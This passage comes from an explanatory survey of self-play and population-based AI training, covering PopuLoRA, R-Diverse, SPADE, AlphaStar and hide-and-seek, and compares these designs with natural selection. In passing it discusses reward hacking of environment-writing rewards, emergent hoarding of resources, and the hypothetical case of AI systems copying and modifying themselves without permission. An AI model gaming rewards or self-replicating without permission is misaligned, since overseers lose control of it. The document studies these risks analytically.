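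An impossible or meaningless instruction can also produce low scores, so this reward can favour instructions that are difficult without being useful. One instruction from late in training asked for a new programming language that combined Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. Kuba and colleagues penalized the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, partly to keep the challenger from writing gibberish. Some runs still degenerated. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, whether or not that helped.

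To fix this, they had the original model rate the quality of each exchange from 0 to 7 and added the rating to both players' rewards. The game was then no longer zero-sum, and training could continue more or less indefinitely.

GPT-4o preferred the trained version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to the original in 40.6% of comparisons. A version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. Both scores are improvements despite being below 50%, because many comparisons end in ties and the original would win only a third against itself. The zero-sum version without the quality rating won 40.1%, so the rating seems to matter more for keeping training stable than for the final score.

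SPIRAL is closer to the self-play of earlier sections. According to *PopuLoRA*, it has one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The reward comes from the result, adjusted for the player's role so that the model gets no credit for an advantage such as moving first.

### Questions that only look different

*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) examines why gains from such training often fade after a few rounds. It focuses on R-Zero, in which a challenger and a solver start as copies of the same model and take turns training.

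R-Zero has no outside checker. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If a share s of the answers agree with the most common one, the challenger earns

min(s, 1 − s) − λP

where P is the share of the current batch that belongs to the same cluster of similarly worded questions, and λ sets the size of this penalty. The first term is highest when half the answers agree.

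Li and colleagues found that the challenger's questions became more repetitive during training, even though the penalty for repetition fell, which made them appear more varied. The penalty covered only the current batch, so it missed questions reused from earlier rounds. It also missed questions that differed in wording but needed nearly the same reasoning. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can have the same solution as one about vehicles and their wheels. Li and colleagues call this the diversity illusion.

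The return of old questions resembles the cycling of agents that train only against their latest version, and R-Diverse also counters it with an archive. It stores useful questions from every round and mixes them into the solver's training, where they make up 30% of the questions. Unlike a hall of fame, the archive is also used to penalize the challenger for new questions that resemble old ones. To compare the reasoning instead of the wording, a second model turns each question into a short program with neutral variable names, and R-Diverse measures how similar the programs are.

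Li and colleagues compared several methods on two sizes of the Qwen3 model. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 52.7 |
| SPIRAL | 47.0 | not given |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

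SPIRAL raised the smaller model's mathematics score by 4.4 points even though the model practised only games. R-Zero did even better in mathematics, but R-Zero, SPIRAL and Absolute Zero are within about one point of each other on an overall average that includes general reasoning.

R-Diverse kept improving for five rounds, while R-Zero typically stalled or declined after three. But with the larger model, R-Diverse led another method, Socratic-Zero, by only 0.4 points. Repetition may not be the only reason R-Zero stalls. Its solver learns from its own most common answers, so no outside check corrects mistakes it makes consistently.

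### PopuLoRA's teachers and students

In Absolute Zero, the same network writes a problem and tries to solve it to determine how hard it is. *PopuLoRA* splits these roles between teachers and students, training four of each together.

Training eight full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would take a lot of memory, so each teacher or student is a small adapter attached to one shared, frozen model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. An adapter adds a correction to some of the model's large parameter tables, and each correction is the product of two much thinner tables. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, an adapter of the width used here would train 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

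Each of the 200 training steps works as follows:

1. The trainer pairs each teacher with a student, using prioritized matchmaking that favours evenly matched pairs.
2. Each teacher writes 72 problems of the three types from Absolute Zero, and Python rejects any that don't work.
3. The student attempts each remaining problem eight times.
4. Every adapter takes a gradient step based on its own rewards.

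In the table of rewards, ρ is the share of the student's attempts at a problem that succeed.

| Role | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Student | correct answer | +1 |
| Student | wrong answer in a valid format | −0.5 |
| Student | invalid format | −1 |
| Teacher | program doesn't run or gives inconsistent results | −1 |
| Teacher | student never succeeds (ρ = 0) | 0 |
| Teacher | any other case | 1 − ρ |

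The last two rows have the same form as the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero, but ρ comes from a different network. The same problem can therefore give a teacher a high reward against one student and a very low reward against another.

After each match, the trainer updates both adapters' skill ratings. The teacher wins if the student solves fewer of the teacher's problems than expected.

### Mutation and crossover

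Every ten steps, the trainer replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each role, which means one teacher and one student. Over 200 steps, this gives 20 rounds of replacement and 40 new adapters, or 19 rounds and 38 adapters if there is no replacement after the final step. On average, the trainer replaces the adapter in each of the eight places about five times.

The replacements are altered versions of highly rated adapters. Unlike the population-based training in Capture the Flag, PopuLoRA mutates the networks themselves and keeps the reward rules fixed.

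Four of its operations are mutations of a single parent:

- Add random noise to the whole adapter.
- Add noise to a random third of its layers.
- Break the correction into components and delete some of them at random.
- Slightly rescale and rotate the components.

The other four are crossovers, which combine two parents:

- Take each layer from one parent or the other at random.
- Take some components from one parent and the rest from the other.
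- Discard a random 70% of the numbers in each parent, scale up the rest to compensate, and average the results.
- Start at the first parent and move to the second or beyond.

The last of these sets each table of numbers in the child to

A₁ + η(A₂ − A₁)

where A₁ and A₂ are the parents' tables and η is a random number between 1 and 1.5. At η = 1 the child is a copy of the second parent. At η = 1.5 it differs from the first parent one and a half times as much as the second parent does. An animal's genes come from its parents, apart from new mutations, so ordinary inheritance has no equivalent of this step.

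In separate tests, children produced by each of the eight operations regained their parents' performance after 10 to 20 further training steps. But replacement rounds happen every ten steps, so a child may face the next round before it has caught up. Crossing two adapters trained on different types of problem produced children that could handle both.

### Harder problems and trivial ones

PopuLoRA compares the population with a single adapter trained by Absolute Zero's method. The single adapter soon solved nearly all its own problems, which became simpler and simpler. On average, its programs became shorter and less deeply nested, with fewer paths and variables. By step 100, one program only multiplied a number by three, though the researchers chose that example because it was the most trivial.

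In the population, all four measures rose, and the teachers kept producing new kinds of problems. The students' success rates fell when teachers found harder problems and rose again as students learned to solve them.

The researchers argue that a single network settles on problems it can reliably write and solve. Adding up its rewards suggests why. As proposer, it earns 1 − ρ for a problem that it sometimes solves. As solver, it earns ρ − 0.5(1 − ρ) per attempt on average, if its answers have a valid format. The total is

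(1 − ρ) + (1.5ρ − 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5ρ

This rises with ρ and reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always succeeds. Training doesn't add the two rewards, but it updates the same parameters for both roles, so the solver's incentive to favor easy problems could influence what the proposer writes. A separate teacher has no such incentive, because it earns nothing when the student always succeeds.

*PopuLoRA* calls the population's behaviour an arms race. Rising complexity supports this, but oscillating success rates alone would also fit a cycle in which teachers return to types of problem students have forgotten. One could distinguish the two by giving students problems from teachers at earlier and later stages of training, as biologists did with water fleas and their parasites. *PopuLoRA* reports matches only between teachers and students from the same stage.

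### Where the gains came from

On LiveCodeBench, a test based on recent programming contests, the population averaged 27.0% and the single adapter 17.3%. Their mean scores on seven mathematics tests were 38.2% and 34.1%, respectively.

The mathematics result is less certain than it looks. A more detailed table in the same paper gives the single adapter a mean of 37.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, and the population about 39.4%. The single adapter also scores higher on two of the seven tests. The population's lead on LiveCodeBench is around ten points in both sets of figures.

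The next table uses the detailed breakdown and gives the students' average for systems with separate roles.

| System | LiveCodeBench | Mathematics | All ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.3 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| Single adapter in both roles | 16.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| One teacher and one student | 17.3 | 40.4 | 45.4 |
| Four teachers and four students | 27.4 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| Eight teachers and eight students, after 100 steps | 20.9 | 36.4 | 42.5 |

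One teacher and one student were enough to prevent the collapse into trivial problems, and they did as well overall as the population of eight. The researchers conclude that separating the roles mainly caused the improvement. The population of eight did clearly better on LiveCodeBench. More varied teachers might explain this, since contest problems differ a lot from the short programs used in training, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The population of 16 had only half as much training, so its lower scores don't show that larger populations are worse.

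It is also unclear whether replacing weak adapters helped. The paper says it tests this separately, but the experiment it refers to varies only the population size. There is no run in which four teachers and four students all keep training by gradient updates, without replacement. The tests of mutation and crossover show that the new adapters recover, but they don't show that replacement improves the population. The smallest system has only one adapter in each role, so there is no stronger one to copy, and it presumably achieved its results without any selection between adapters.

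The comparison matched computing power per adapter, so each of the eight adapters had as much practice and as many updates as the single one, and the population had eight times the total. Because the adapters share most of the calculation, training took only 31% longer, 80 hours instead of 61 on the same hardware. A developer who wants one good model would also need to know how well a single adapter would perform with the additional practice, or how well the best of eight independent runs would.

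All the experiments used the same base model and problems that Python can check. They do not show whether teachers would behave as well with a checker that is easier to fool, as in the Language Self-Play runs that degenerated.

### Building whole environments

Problems can also stay useful when a single model plays both roles. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have such a model write complete environments, such as games or tasks that require several uses of a tool. Each environment is a program with its own rules and rewards, and it comes with a hint.

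The model then attempts each environment with and without the hint. Its reward as designer is the difference between the two success rates. If it succeeds 90% of the time with the hint and 20% without, the reward is 0.7. The reward is zero if the environment is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if it is trivial, because the hint isn't needed.

This reward can still favour useless environments. If the game is to guess a random password, a hint that reveals it would earn the designer a high reward, but the model would learn nothing by playing. Liu and colleagues also check the environments and take measures against reward hacking.

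They also found it important to base the environments on documents from a large collection of text and to give the designer a memory of its earlier work. Documents bring in outside information, which a model that learns only from itself lacks. The memory serves a purpose similar to that of R-Diverse's archive.

The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning than the strongest alternative trained on fixed environments. The environments required longer interactions as training went on. A single model can therefore generate increasingly demanding tasks for its own training, at least with a suitable reward and outside material.

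### What leading developers disclose

Leading developers seem to rely heavily on pools of training environments, written by people or programs, that stay fixed as the model improves. Liu and colleagues cite press reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments, and that start-ups have raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build them.

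Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) explains this preference by saying that self-play lost momentum when reinforcement learning with checkable rewards proved simpler and more immediately practical. Skild AI has an interest in reviving self-play, since the company trains robot controllers to play soccer against recent versions of themselves.

A common form of this simpler training does compare a model's answers with one another. GRPO, the method used in SPADE, samples a group of answers to the same question and turns each answer's reward r into

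(r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

An answer therefore gets less credit if the others are also good. But on a fixed problem with a fixed checker, an answer's correctness doesn't depend on the others, so the comparison never changes which answers are best, and the ranking can't cycle as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

Public documents reveal little about whether the strongest models also train against one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and describes further training to make the model an assistant with the intended values. Its section on training doesn't mention self-play or co-trained populations. The use of synthetic data does not imply co-training, because a finished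 model can produce data for a new one without learning itself.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and the model's system card also mentions improvements to grading during reinforcement learning. Both descriptions would fit either training on a fixed set of problems or training with a model that writes new ones. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about Anthropic's earlier Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed.

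A developer's silence about self-play is only weak evidence that the developer doesn't use it. Large companies have studied the idea. Language Self-Play was written mostly by researchers at Meta Superintelligence Labs, but its experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model and do not show how Meta trains its main models.

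## How far these designs resemble natural selection

The table compares the cases by the four features of natural selection, with ordinary training of a single model added as a baseline.

| Training design | Payoff depends on opponents | Variants coexist | Successful variants replace others | Later versions inherit learned changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, fixed objective | no | no | no | yes, in a single line |
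| Self-play in the disc game | yes | no | no | yes, in a single line |
| KataGo | yes | no | no | yes, in a single line |
| PSRO in Blotto and Lotto | yes | yes, but only the newest learn | no | optional |
| AlphaStar's final league | yes | yes, 12 learning agents and many frozen copies | no | yes, until an exploiter resets |
| Capture the Flag | yes | yes, all learning | yes | yes |
| Digital Red Queen | yes | yes, but past champions are frozen | yes, within each round | yes |
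| *PopuLoRA* | yes | yes, all learning | yes | yes |

Payoffs depend on opponents in every competitive design, even when one network plays against its own copy. In the disc game, this dependence was enough to cause endless cycling. Capture the Flag has all four features of natural selection, yet its agents kept getting stronger by human standards, so selection among variants does not guarantee cycling.

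The designs differ most in what happens to a successful variant. In Capture the Flag and *PopuLoRA*, altered copies of it replace weaker variants. Digital Red Queen does the same with candidate programs during each round and then freezes the winner. In AlphaStar's final league, frozen players leave no descendants and stay in the pool, whatever their results. Those results only affect how often each one serves as an opponent, according to a rule the designers wrote.

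The opponents that a learning agent faces can change much as they would under natural selection. A strategy that beats the agent becomes more common among its opponents, then fades once the agent has learned to counter it. But in the replicator equation, a variant grows in proportion to its current share, so a rare one needs time to spread. In the league, a single new exploiter can immediately take up most of a main agent's prioritized games. The exploiter is also played more often without being copied, so nothing it has learned passes to a descendant.

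### The evolutionary reading of AlphaStar

Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019), in *AlphaStar: An Evolutionary Computation Perspective*, argue that AlphaStar is best understood partly as an evolutionary algorithm. They find Lamarckian evolution, competitive co-evolution and quality diversity in its design. They wrote about the January 2019 version, before DeepMind had published a full technical description.

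In Lamarckian evolution, offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. Arulkumaran and colleagues see population-based training as Lamarckian because the copy that replaces a weak network keeps everything its source has learned. The population isn't divided into separate generations, so good networks stay in it longer.

The January league, as DeepMind describes it, only partly resembles natural selection. New agents branched off from existing ones and kept everything their parents had learned, which is Lamarckian inheritance. The parents stayed in the pool as frozen opponents, and DeepMind doesn't describe any agents being overwritten or removed. It also doesn't say that winners branched more often than losers, so the link between success and reproduction is unclear.

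The final league fits this description even less. Its 12 learning agents kept their roles throughout, none copied another, and resets erased what exploiters had learned. According to DeepMind (2019), this league started only from networks trained to imitate human players and used no agents from earlier experiments.

The term "competitive co-evolution" fits both versions. Arulkumaran and colleagues treat it as a broader category than self-play, because it also covers algorithms that test each agent against a whole population instead of just its predecessors. Applying the term is a modest claim, since it requires only that agents train against one another.

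Quality-diversity methods, such as the MAP-Elites grid in Digital Red Queen, search for many good solutions of different kinds. The January league did something similar, since one agent might have to win while building more of a certain unit. Arulkumaran and colleagues suggested that researchers might derive descriptions of behaviour like this from human games. The final league did much the same by rewarding main agents for following strategies taken from human games. Unlike MAP-Elites, which keeps only the best solution of each kind, the league kept every frozen player.

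The evolutionary reading therefore fits the January version better than the final one. It is also a weaker claim than it may seem, because in computer science "evolutionary" describes a family of algorithms that vary and select solutions, even when their designers make many of the decisions that are settled in nature by survival and reproduction.

### Do the cases cycle or escalate?

Win rates within a pool can't settle this, so the best evidence comes from opponents or tests outside it.

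Games against human players gave an outside measure of AlphaStar's progress. Vinyals and colleagues tested it on the public ladder at three points in training. It rose from the top 16% of players before league training to the top 0.5% after 27 days, and the final agents were on average in the top 0.15%. A league that only rotated among strategies would probably not rise like this. AlphaStar also did better over time against opponents trained to follow hand-picked strategies.

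Competition in Capture the Flag also escalated. In the final tests by Jaderberg and colleagues, on maps new to both sides, a team of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans. Some tactics appeared and then disappeared during training, but this would be a cycle only if old tactics returned.

In Core War, successive champions kept improving against human-written programs, even in the runs with the most rock-paper-scissors trios (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A).

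The language models in *PopuLoRA* are harder to judge because the swings in their performance don't, on their own, rule out cycling. The lead alternated between teachers and students, and these swings were more pronounced in larger populations. Students' success at predicting a program's output rose and fell quickly, while their success at the other two types of problem changed more slowly.

Two other results suggest that the population did more than repeat the same problems. *PopuLoRA* divided the possible program structures into 4,096 cells and recorded which ones the teachers' problems reached. The population was still reaching new cells at the end of training, whereas teachers that only repeated a fixed round of problems would have stopped finding new ones. The finished students also scored higher than the original model on outside tests of code and mathematics. The population most likely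 oscillated while improving overall, although the outside tests compare only the beginning and end of training.

The two resource-allocation games provide less evidence of escalation, because the researchers compared the populations only with one another. KataGo clearly escalated, even though it is vulnerable to ring attacks.

Endless cycling is clearest in the simplest case, where an agent plays a purely cyclic game and trains only against its latest version. Agents in the larger systems mostly kept improving, possibly because the designers prevented cycling or because general skill matters more in those games than in rock-paper-scissors.

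### A cycle longer than anyone could play through

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first.

The proof relies on players communicating through their moves. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information before either winning or losing becomes impossible. With n bits, a player can send any of 2ⁿ different numbers. They then construct the strategies as follows:

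1. Give each of 2ⁿ strategies its own number, and give all of them the same table of who should beat whom.
2. Have both players use their early moves to send their numbers.
3. Have each player look up the result in the table and play to bring it about. In Go, the player who should lose can simply resign.

The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one gigantic cycle. To show how much players can communicate in Go, Czarnecki and colleagues divide the board into two halves with 180 points each. Each player places stones only in their own half, leaving one point empty so that no stones are captured. The first stone can go on any of 180 points, the next on any of 179, and so on, which allows each player to send

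log₂(180 × 179 × … × 1) ≈ 1,094 bits

and therefore more than the 1,000 bits that the result needs.

The same argument applies to many other games. Tic-tac-toe allows about 5.6 bits, enough for any pattern of results among 47 strategies. For a ten-minute game of StarCraft, the researchers count 60 small actions per second and get at least 36,000 bits. The theorem gives only a lower bound, since rock-paper-scissors allows zero bits, because the first move decides the result, but is still cyclic.

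These cycles consist of absurd strategies that resign winning positions whenever a table specifies it. They show that no general rule prevents a Go program from cycling through the same strategies for longer than the age of the universe, but not that any training method would encounter such a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues consider it unlikely that humans would ever play this way.

### The spinning top

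Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that the games people enjoy have a common shape. Players need to feel that practice makes them better, so the game must depend strongly on skill. They also like to have different styles, which can counter one another. Few styles are good enough for the highest level, and few strategies are bad enough to lose to everything else. If height represents skill and width represents how much the strategies at that level beat one another in cycles, the game looks like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

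A simplified version divides strategies into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles exist only within layers. From top to bottom, the layers grow and then shrink. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had one more strategy that beat all the others and another that lost to all the others, its layers would contain one, three and one strategies.

This model helps explain why populations are useful. Suppose the trainer keeps a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces the oldest with one that beats every current member. A population of one is plain self-play, which can cycle forever. But if the population includes both rock and paper, no move in the middle layer beats both, so the next strategy has to come from the layer above.

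Czarnecki and colleagues proved that this kind of training reaches the top layer if the population is large enough to hold an entire layer. The population must be as large as the widest layer if all its members start below that layer, but only as large as the highest layer it has reached if at least one member starts above the widest. An agent that starts from human play or uses search may need a less varied pool, because it starts above much of the cycling. The theorem assumes that the trainer can always find a strategy that beats the whole population, which may be hard in practice.

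Real games don't divide into such clean layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues introduce a looser method called Nash clustering:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of all the strategies under study.
2. Put every strategy with positive probability in the first cluster.
3. Remove these strategies and repeat with the rest until none are left.

When several equilibria are possible, the method chooses the one that spreads probability most evenly. The size of a cluster then indicates how much cycling there is at that level of skill. If Cᵢ is the i-th cluster, then

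v(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) ≥ 0 whenever i < j

where v is the relative population performance of one cluster against another. An earlier cluster as a whole never does worse than a later one, because its mixture is an equilibrium against everything that was left when the trainer formed it. Individual members can still lose to members of later clusters.

If a population contains an entire cluster, any new strategy that beats all its members must come from an earlier cluster. Otherwise the new strategy would also beat the cluster's equilibrium mixture, which no strategy left at that stage can do. On this account, a league needs to cover the main styles at its current level, but it doesn't need to keep every weaker strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues see AlphaStar's exploiters as an attempt to provide this coverage.

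### Evidence from nine games

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it where completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a small board, Quoridor and Go on two small board sizes each, and StarCraft II. For StarCraft II, they used the results from AlphaStar's league. For each of the other games, they created about 1,000 players from search programs with different search depths and random choices, including some that tried to lose. In every game, the clusters were largest at medium skill and shrank towards the top and bottom.

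In simulations with populations of different sizes, the trainer replaced the oldest member with the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but those above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost all the experiments.

Two artificial games behaved differently. In the disc game, no population size prevented cycling. In a version of Colonel Blotto, the clusters kept growing as skill rose, because strong play requires mixing more and more allocations. This limits how far the results of the Blotto experiments with PSRO apply to other games, since a method that works when cycles are widest at the highest skill levels may help less where those cycles are narrow.

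The evidence also has limits. The Go boards measured only three by three and four by four points, compared with 19 by 19 on a standard board. The deepest searches can solve tic-tac-toe, and players who never lose can't be part of a cycle, so some narrowing at the top was inevitable. The StarCraft data come from a single training run in which later agents learned to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that these data describe the strategies AlphaStar produced rather than StarCraft II as a whole.

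### Cycles in human games

Other researchers have looked for the same shape in games between people. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used records of more than a billion games from two online chess sites to measure the size of Nash clusters and the number of rock-paper-scissors trios at each rating level. Both measures peaked at middle ratings and fell towards the extremes.

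The peak was at ratings of about 1,300 to 1,700, which were also the most common ratings. Sanjaya and colleagues think cycles make it harder to progress beyond this level, and suggest that players there learn a wider variety of openings. But the overlap is only a correlation, and there are many other reasons why most players have average ratings.

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The researchers grouped players by rating and calculated how each group did against the others. When two groups had no recorded games against each other, they used the result the Elo formula predicts. Elo predictions are transitive by design, so this could make cycles seem rarer at the extremes, where there are presumably fewer games.

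Both studies of human play also measure cycles using the average results of players grouped by rating. Each group may include many styles that beat one another, and averaging hides those differences. The studies support the spinning top as a description of how rating groups do against one another, but they can't show how many cycles exist among individual strategies.

Li and colleagues also found a possible cycle among three successive versions of a xiangqi program trained by self-play. Each version beat one of the other two and lost to the other, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63% over at least 100 games per pair. If each pair played only about 100 games, the 54% could easily be due to chance, and there is a cycle only if all three results are real.

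### Strong systems can still be exploitable

Results from xiangqi suggest that a very strong program can still have exploitable weaknesses, even if cycles become rarer among the strongest players. Li and colleagues say their self-play program was about as strong as a 9-dan player, but an opponent trained specifically against it won 25.5% of games.

They then trained JiangJun, which combines search with a form of PSRO that removes the lowest-weight policy when a new one joins. JiangJun beat the self-play program 85% of the time at one point in training, and a similarly trained attacker won only 8.4% of games against it. Training with a population seems to have made the program stronger and less exploitable. But JiangJun won 99.4% of its games against people on a public app, so results against ordinary opponents showed little about how often an attacker could beat it.

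Go is a more serious problem for the spinning top. KataGo, human amateurs and the attacker trained against KataGo form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, so Nash clustering of these three players would put them in one cluster, and the layered model would have to put them in one layer, even though KataGo is superhuman.

A sample without trained attackers would miss this cycle, so the narrow top in the nine games may partly reflect how the researchers chose the players. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can produce weak strategies that beat only a particular target, such as AlphaStar's exploiters, and that cycles may affect algorithms much more than people.

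The spinning-top model still helps explain why ordinary training tends to make progress. It describes how strategies in a broad sample compare with one another, while exploitability depends on the most damaging opponent that anyone could find.

### Keeping the pressure without the cycle

Most leagues try to prevent one form of Red Queen dynamics, cycling, while encouraging another. Vinyals and colleagues designed AlphaStar's league partly to avoid the cycles that self-play can fall into. Kumar and colleagues left past champions unchanged because earlier research had shown that playing against old opponents makes self-play more stable and less cyclic.

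In fluctuating selection, the pressure to keep defences against a type disappears when the type does, so the type could do well if it returned. An archive of past models maintains that pressure, and prioritized matchmaking concentrates it on effective strategies, even rare ones. Models therefore train against rare strategies that might have prospered in nature because few others were adapted to them.

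The remaining resemblance to natural selection is the pressure to improve that comes from meeting capable opponents. A league resembles an arms race in which old strategies remain a threat, because it keeps earlier agents as opponents. But it can preserve only strategies that some agent has found.

Capture the Flag and *PopuLoRA*, however, had no frozen opponents, so whole populations could in principle have cycled through strategies without improving overall. They may have avoided this partly because their tasks reward general skill. For instance, Capture the Flag used new maps in every game, and navigating well helps against any opponent.

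### Does AI training lack evolution's competition?

An agent trained in a zero-sum game gains when its rival does worse. AlphaStar's agents were rewarded when their opponents lost, and this shaped their parameters through gradient updates alone, without any reproduction. The simplest version of the argument from missing rivals, that a model never gained from putting a rival at a disadvantage, is therefore false for such agents.

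An opponent in a game is different from a rival for a place in the next generation. An AlphaStar agent benefits from destroying its opponent's base, but in the final league it could not gain by having its network copied over another's. By this distinction, the league lacks an important part of evolutionary competition, even though it trains agents to defeat one another.

In Capture the Flag, rivalry within games overlaps with rivalry for survival, because winning raises the rating that protects an agent from replacement. *PopuLoRA* also removes whole adapters for performing badly. These systems are exceptions to Drexler's view that selection in machine learning does not act on whole systems.

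Defenders of the argument can reply that this selection plays a small part. Gradient updates must have produced nearly all of the skill in Capture the Flag, and *PopuLoRA* attributes new behaviour to such updates, while evolution only recombines and alters existing adapters. Designers also decide when replacement happens and what counts as success. As far as developers have disclosed, the strongest language models learn mainly from human text and from tasks that don't adapt to them, so the argument may still be largely right about the models people worry about most.

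Those who expect competition to become more important can point out that developers could add the missing features. *PopuLoRA* created each new adapter from its parents in seconds. Kumar and colleagues note that most work on evolving programs with language models uses fixed objectives, unlike biological evolution. They expect Red Queen dynamics to appear as more AI systems interact in the real world, for example between cyber attackers and defenders.

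Outside training, no designer would choose all the opponents or keep every old strategy as a test, so cycling would be harder to prevent. Developers would still make the next generation of models, unless AI systems could copy and modify themselves without permission. In that case, the systems' own success could determine which variants spread.

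## What kinds of goals competition rewards

A zero-sum game rewards an agent when its rival loses, but the agent doesn't necessarily want its rival to lose. The reward makes some behaviour more likely, and the trained network may or may not contain anything that could reasonably be called a goal.

### Rewards, behaviour and goals

In rock-paper-scissors, a reward for winning against an opponent who always plays rock favours always playing paper. A policy can learn this as a habit, without any representation of winning or of the opponent. If the opponent then switches to scissors, such a policy keeps playing paper and loses every round.

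A larger network might learn something closer to a goal, meaning a preference for certain outcomes that guides its actions even in unfamiliar situations. But good results in training don't show which goal it has learned. Suppose an agent earns points for staying out of sight and learns to block the door of a room. It might be trying to stay hidden, or to keep doors blocked whether or not anyone is looking. It might also have learned a routine for rooms of that kind, without any goal. All three earn the same reward in training and lead to different actions only in a new situation, such as a room with a large window, where blocking the door doesn't hide the agent.

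Similarly, natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, but it did not make humans pursue that aim directly. In *Shaping safer goals*, a series of posts about making AI systems safer when they train among other agents, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that this aim was too abstract for human motivational systems to acquire easily.

It is easier to identify the behaviour a competition rewards than the goals it produces, even when the rewards themselves evolve, as in Capture the Flag.

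### What the cases reward

| What earns reward | Where | Behaviour it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Beating many opponents, especially the hardest | AlphaStar's main agents | strategies that work against the whole league |
| Beating one opponent | attackers trained against KataGo | provoking that opponent's particular mistakes |
| Beating an equilibrium mixture | PSRO | doing well on average against opponents that are hard to exploit |
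| Setting hard but solvable problems | *PopuLoRA*'s teachers | finding the limits of what a student can do |
| Running for longer than other programs | Core War | staying alive and stopping the others |

Beating one opponent can require very little general ability, which is why the attackers that beat the Go program KataGo lose to human amateurs. In PSRO, being hard to exploit is a property of the whole mixture of policies. Each policy is rewarded only for winning, so no single policy has to be hard to exploit or represent that as a goal.

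Competition also doesn't always favour taking as much as possible, since the resources worth controlling depend on the game. In Core War, the fittest programs typically ran many processes but used little of the memory.

### When another's loss is a gain

In a two-player zero-sum game, the rewards of agents A and B satisfy

r_A = −r_B

In a two-player zero-sum game, r_A = −r_B, so any action that loses B a point gains A a point, even if it does nothing else for A. If each agent instead solves its own fixed set of problems, B's failures don't affect A's reward. If they are teammates with a shared reward, r_A = r_B, and any action that lowers B's reward lowers A's by the same amount.

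*PopuLoRA* falls between these cases. The table shows the rewards for one problem that a student attempts eight times, assuming all the answers have a valid format.

| Successful attempts | Teacher's reward | Student's average reward per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

As the student's successes fall from eight to one, each additional failure raises the teacher's reward by 0.125 and lowers the student's by about 0.19. The last failure, which leaves no successes, lowers both rewards. The teacher therefore gains by making problems harder only up to a point. If the student has almost no chance of solving a problem, the teacher would gain from a more capable student. In Language Self-Play, the challenger's reward had no such turning point, and the researchers had to add a quality rating to discourage useless instructions.

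Teachers get zero reward for problems the student doesn't solve, but this doesn't make them helpful, because their reward depends on how the student does now and not on whether the student learns anything.

Replacement may also reward different behaviour from gradient training. A teacher's skill rating rises when the student solves fewer problems than expected. If unsolvable problems count towards the rating, selection among the adapters would favour some teachers that the gradient discourages. Designers who combine gradient training with differential copying have to check what each one rewards.

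### Hide-and-seek

An OpenAI experiment showed how far behaviour can go beyond what the reward specifies. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab the boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

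At each step, hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers earned the opposite. The seekers couldn't move during the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and neither team earned anything during that period. Agents lost 10 points for going too far outside the arena and earned nothing for touching a box or ramp.

The agents learned by self-play and went through six stages:

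1. Seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get over the walls of the shelters.
4. Some 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and rode it to the shelter. The simulation allowed an agent to push itself along while standing on a box it was holding.
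6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

In stages four and six, the hiders took control of objects mainly to keep them from the seekers. A ramp at the edge of the arena is no use to a hider, but under the zero-sum reward hiders gain by keeping seekers from using it. Competition therefore favoured control of resources without any explicit reward for it. Hiders also cooperated within their teams. During the preparation phase, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more.

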